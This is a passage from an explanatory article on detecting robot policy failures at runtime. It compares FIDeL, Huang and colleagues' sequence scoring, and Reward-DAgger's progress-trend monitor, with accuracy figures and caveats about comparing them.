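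FIDeL has particular trouble with tasks where the order of actions matters. If a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong order, each image may look exactly like one from a demonstration. Small misplacements can also go undetected, because the matching allows a patch to correspond to a neighbouring one.

Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring short sequences. Their model uses recent images and the robot's commands to score how plausible the image a few steps later is. If the camera freezes, its image still looks familiar but doesn't fit commands that should have moved the arm. On four surgical tasks, the method caught 95.6% of failures with the best-performing camera view and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Over four separately trained models, the averages were 93.4% and 4.7%. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, and these may have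 been easier to detect than natural ones.

### Watching progress instead of novelty

A robot can also fail while doing something entirely familiar, such as reaching for a block again and again and missing it each time. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, don't measure novelty at all. A general-purpose model, Robometer-4B, watches the camera images and estimates from the written instruction how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The monitor then asks a person to take over if either of two things happens:

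- Progress falls steadily over the last 75 steps, by at least 0.05. This covers failures such as a dropped object.
- Progress shows no upward trend over the last 225 steps. This covers a robot that is stuck.

The monitor measures trends with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if every estimate is higher than the one before and −1 if every estimate is lower. The first rule requires a value below −0.9 and the second a value below 0. The minimum drop is necessary because the correlation ignores how much the estimates change. Estimates of 0.600, 0.599 and 0.598 have a correlation of −1, and so do estimates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

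On each of four simulated LIBERO tasks, this method's best balanced accuracy was at least 96%, higher than that of any competing method, including logpZO. The method needed 30% to 45% of the maximum run length to reach 95%, depending on the task. The alarm could come earlier at lower accuracy, where logpZO was sometimes competitive.

These figures don't show that Reward-DAgger is 18 points better than FIPER:

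| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | What counts as one case | How the researchers set the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 78% | A run | Average over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10% |
| FIDeL | 80% | An image | Conformal limits, then a vision-language filter |
| Reward-DAgger | At least 96% | A run | Best of many settings, tested on held-out runs |

The tasks also differ. Li and colleagues used both failed and successful runs to choose the settings for their two rules, so the monitor still depends on failure examples, although a new task may not need any of its own. On average, settings tuned on three tasks worked as well on a fourth as settings tuned on that task, though alarms came about 7% later. There were exceptions, including one set of settings that lost 11 percentage points of accuracy on another task.

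Li and colleagues mainly use the monitor to decide when a person should provide corrections in a form of DAgger. On a real robot arm, two rounds of corrections raised a policy's success rate from 65% to 80% when stacking blocks, and from 20% to 40% when putting a marker in a cup. Each rate comes from only 20 runs. They left logpZO out of this test because every policy update would have required new runs to retrain and recalibrate it, and thresholds based on 20 runs were very unstable. Their own monitor doesn't depend on how the policy works, so they kept the same settings throughout.

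Monitoring progress detects failures late, because progress stalls or falls only after something has gone wrong. A robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before the second rule applies. That delay matters little if a person can put the block back. With the obstacle in front of Lee and colleagues' car, progress along the track would look normal until the collision, so a monitor there has to respond to the unfamiliar object.
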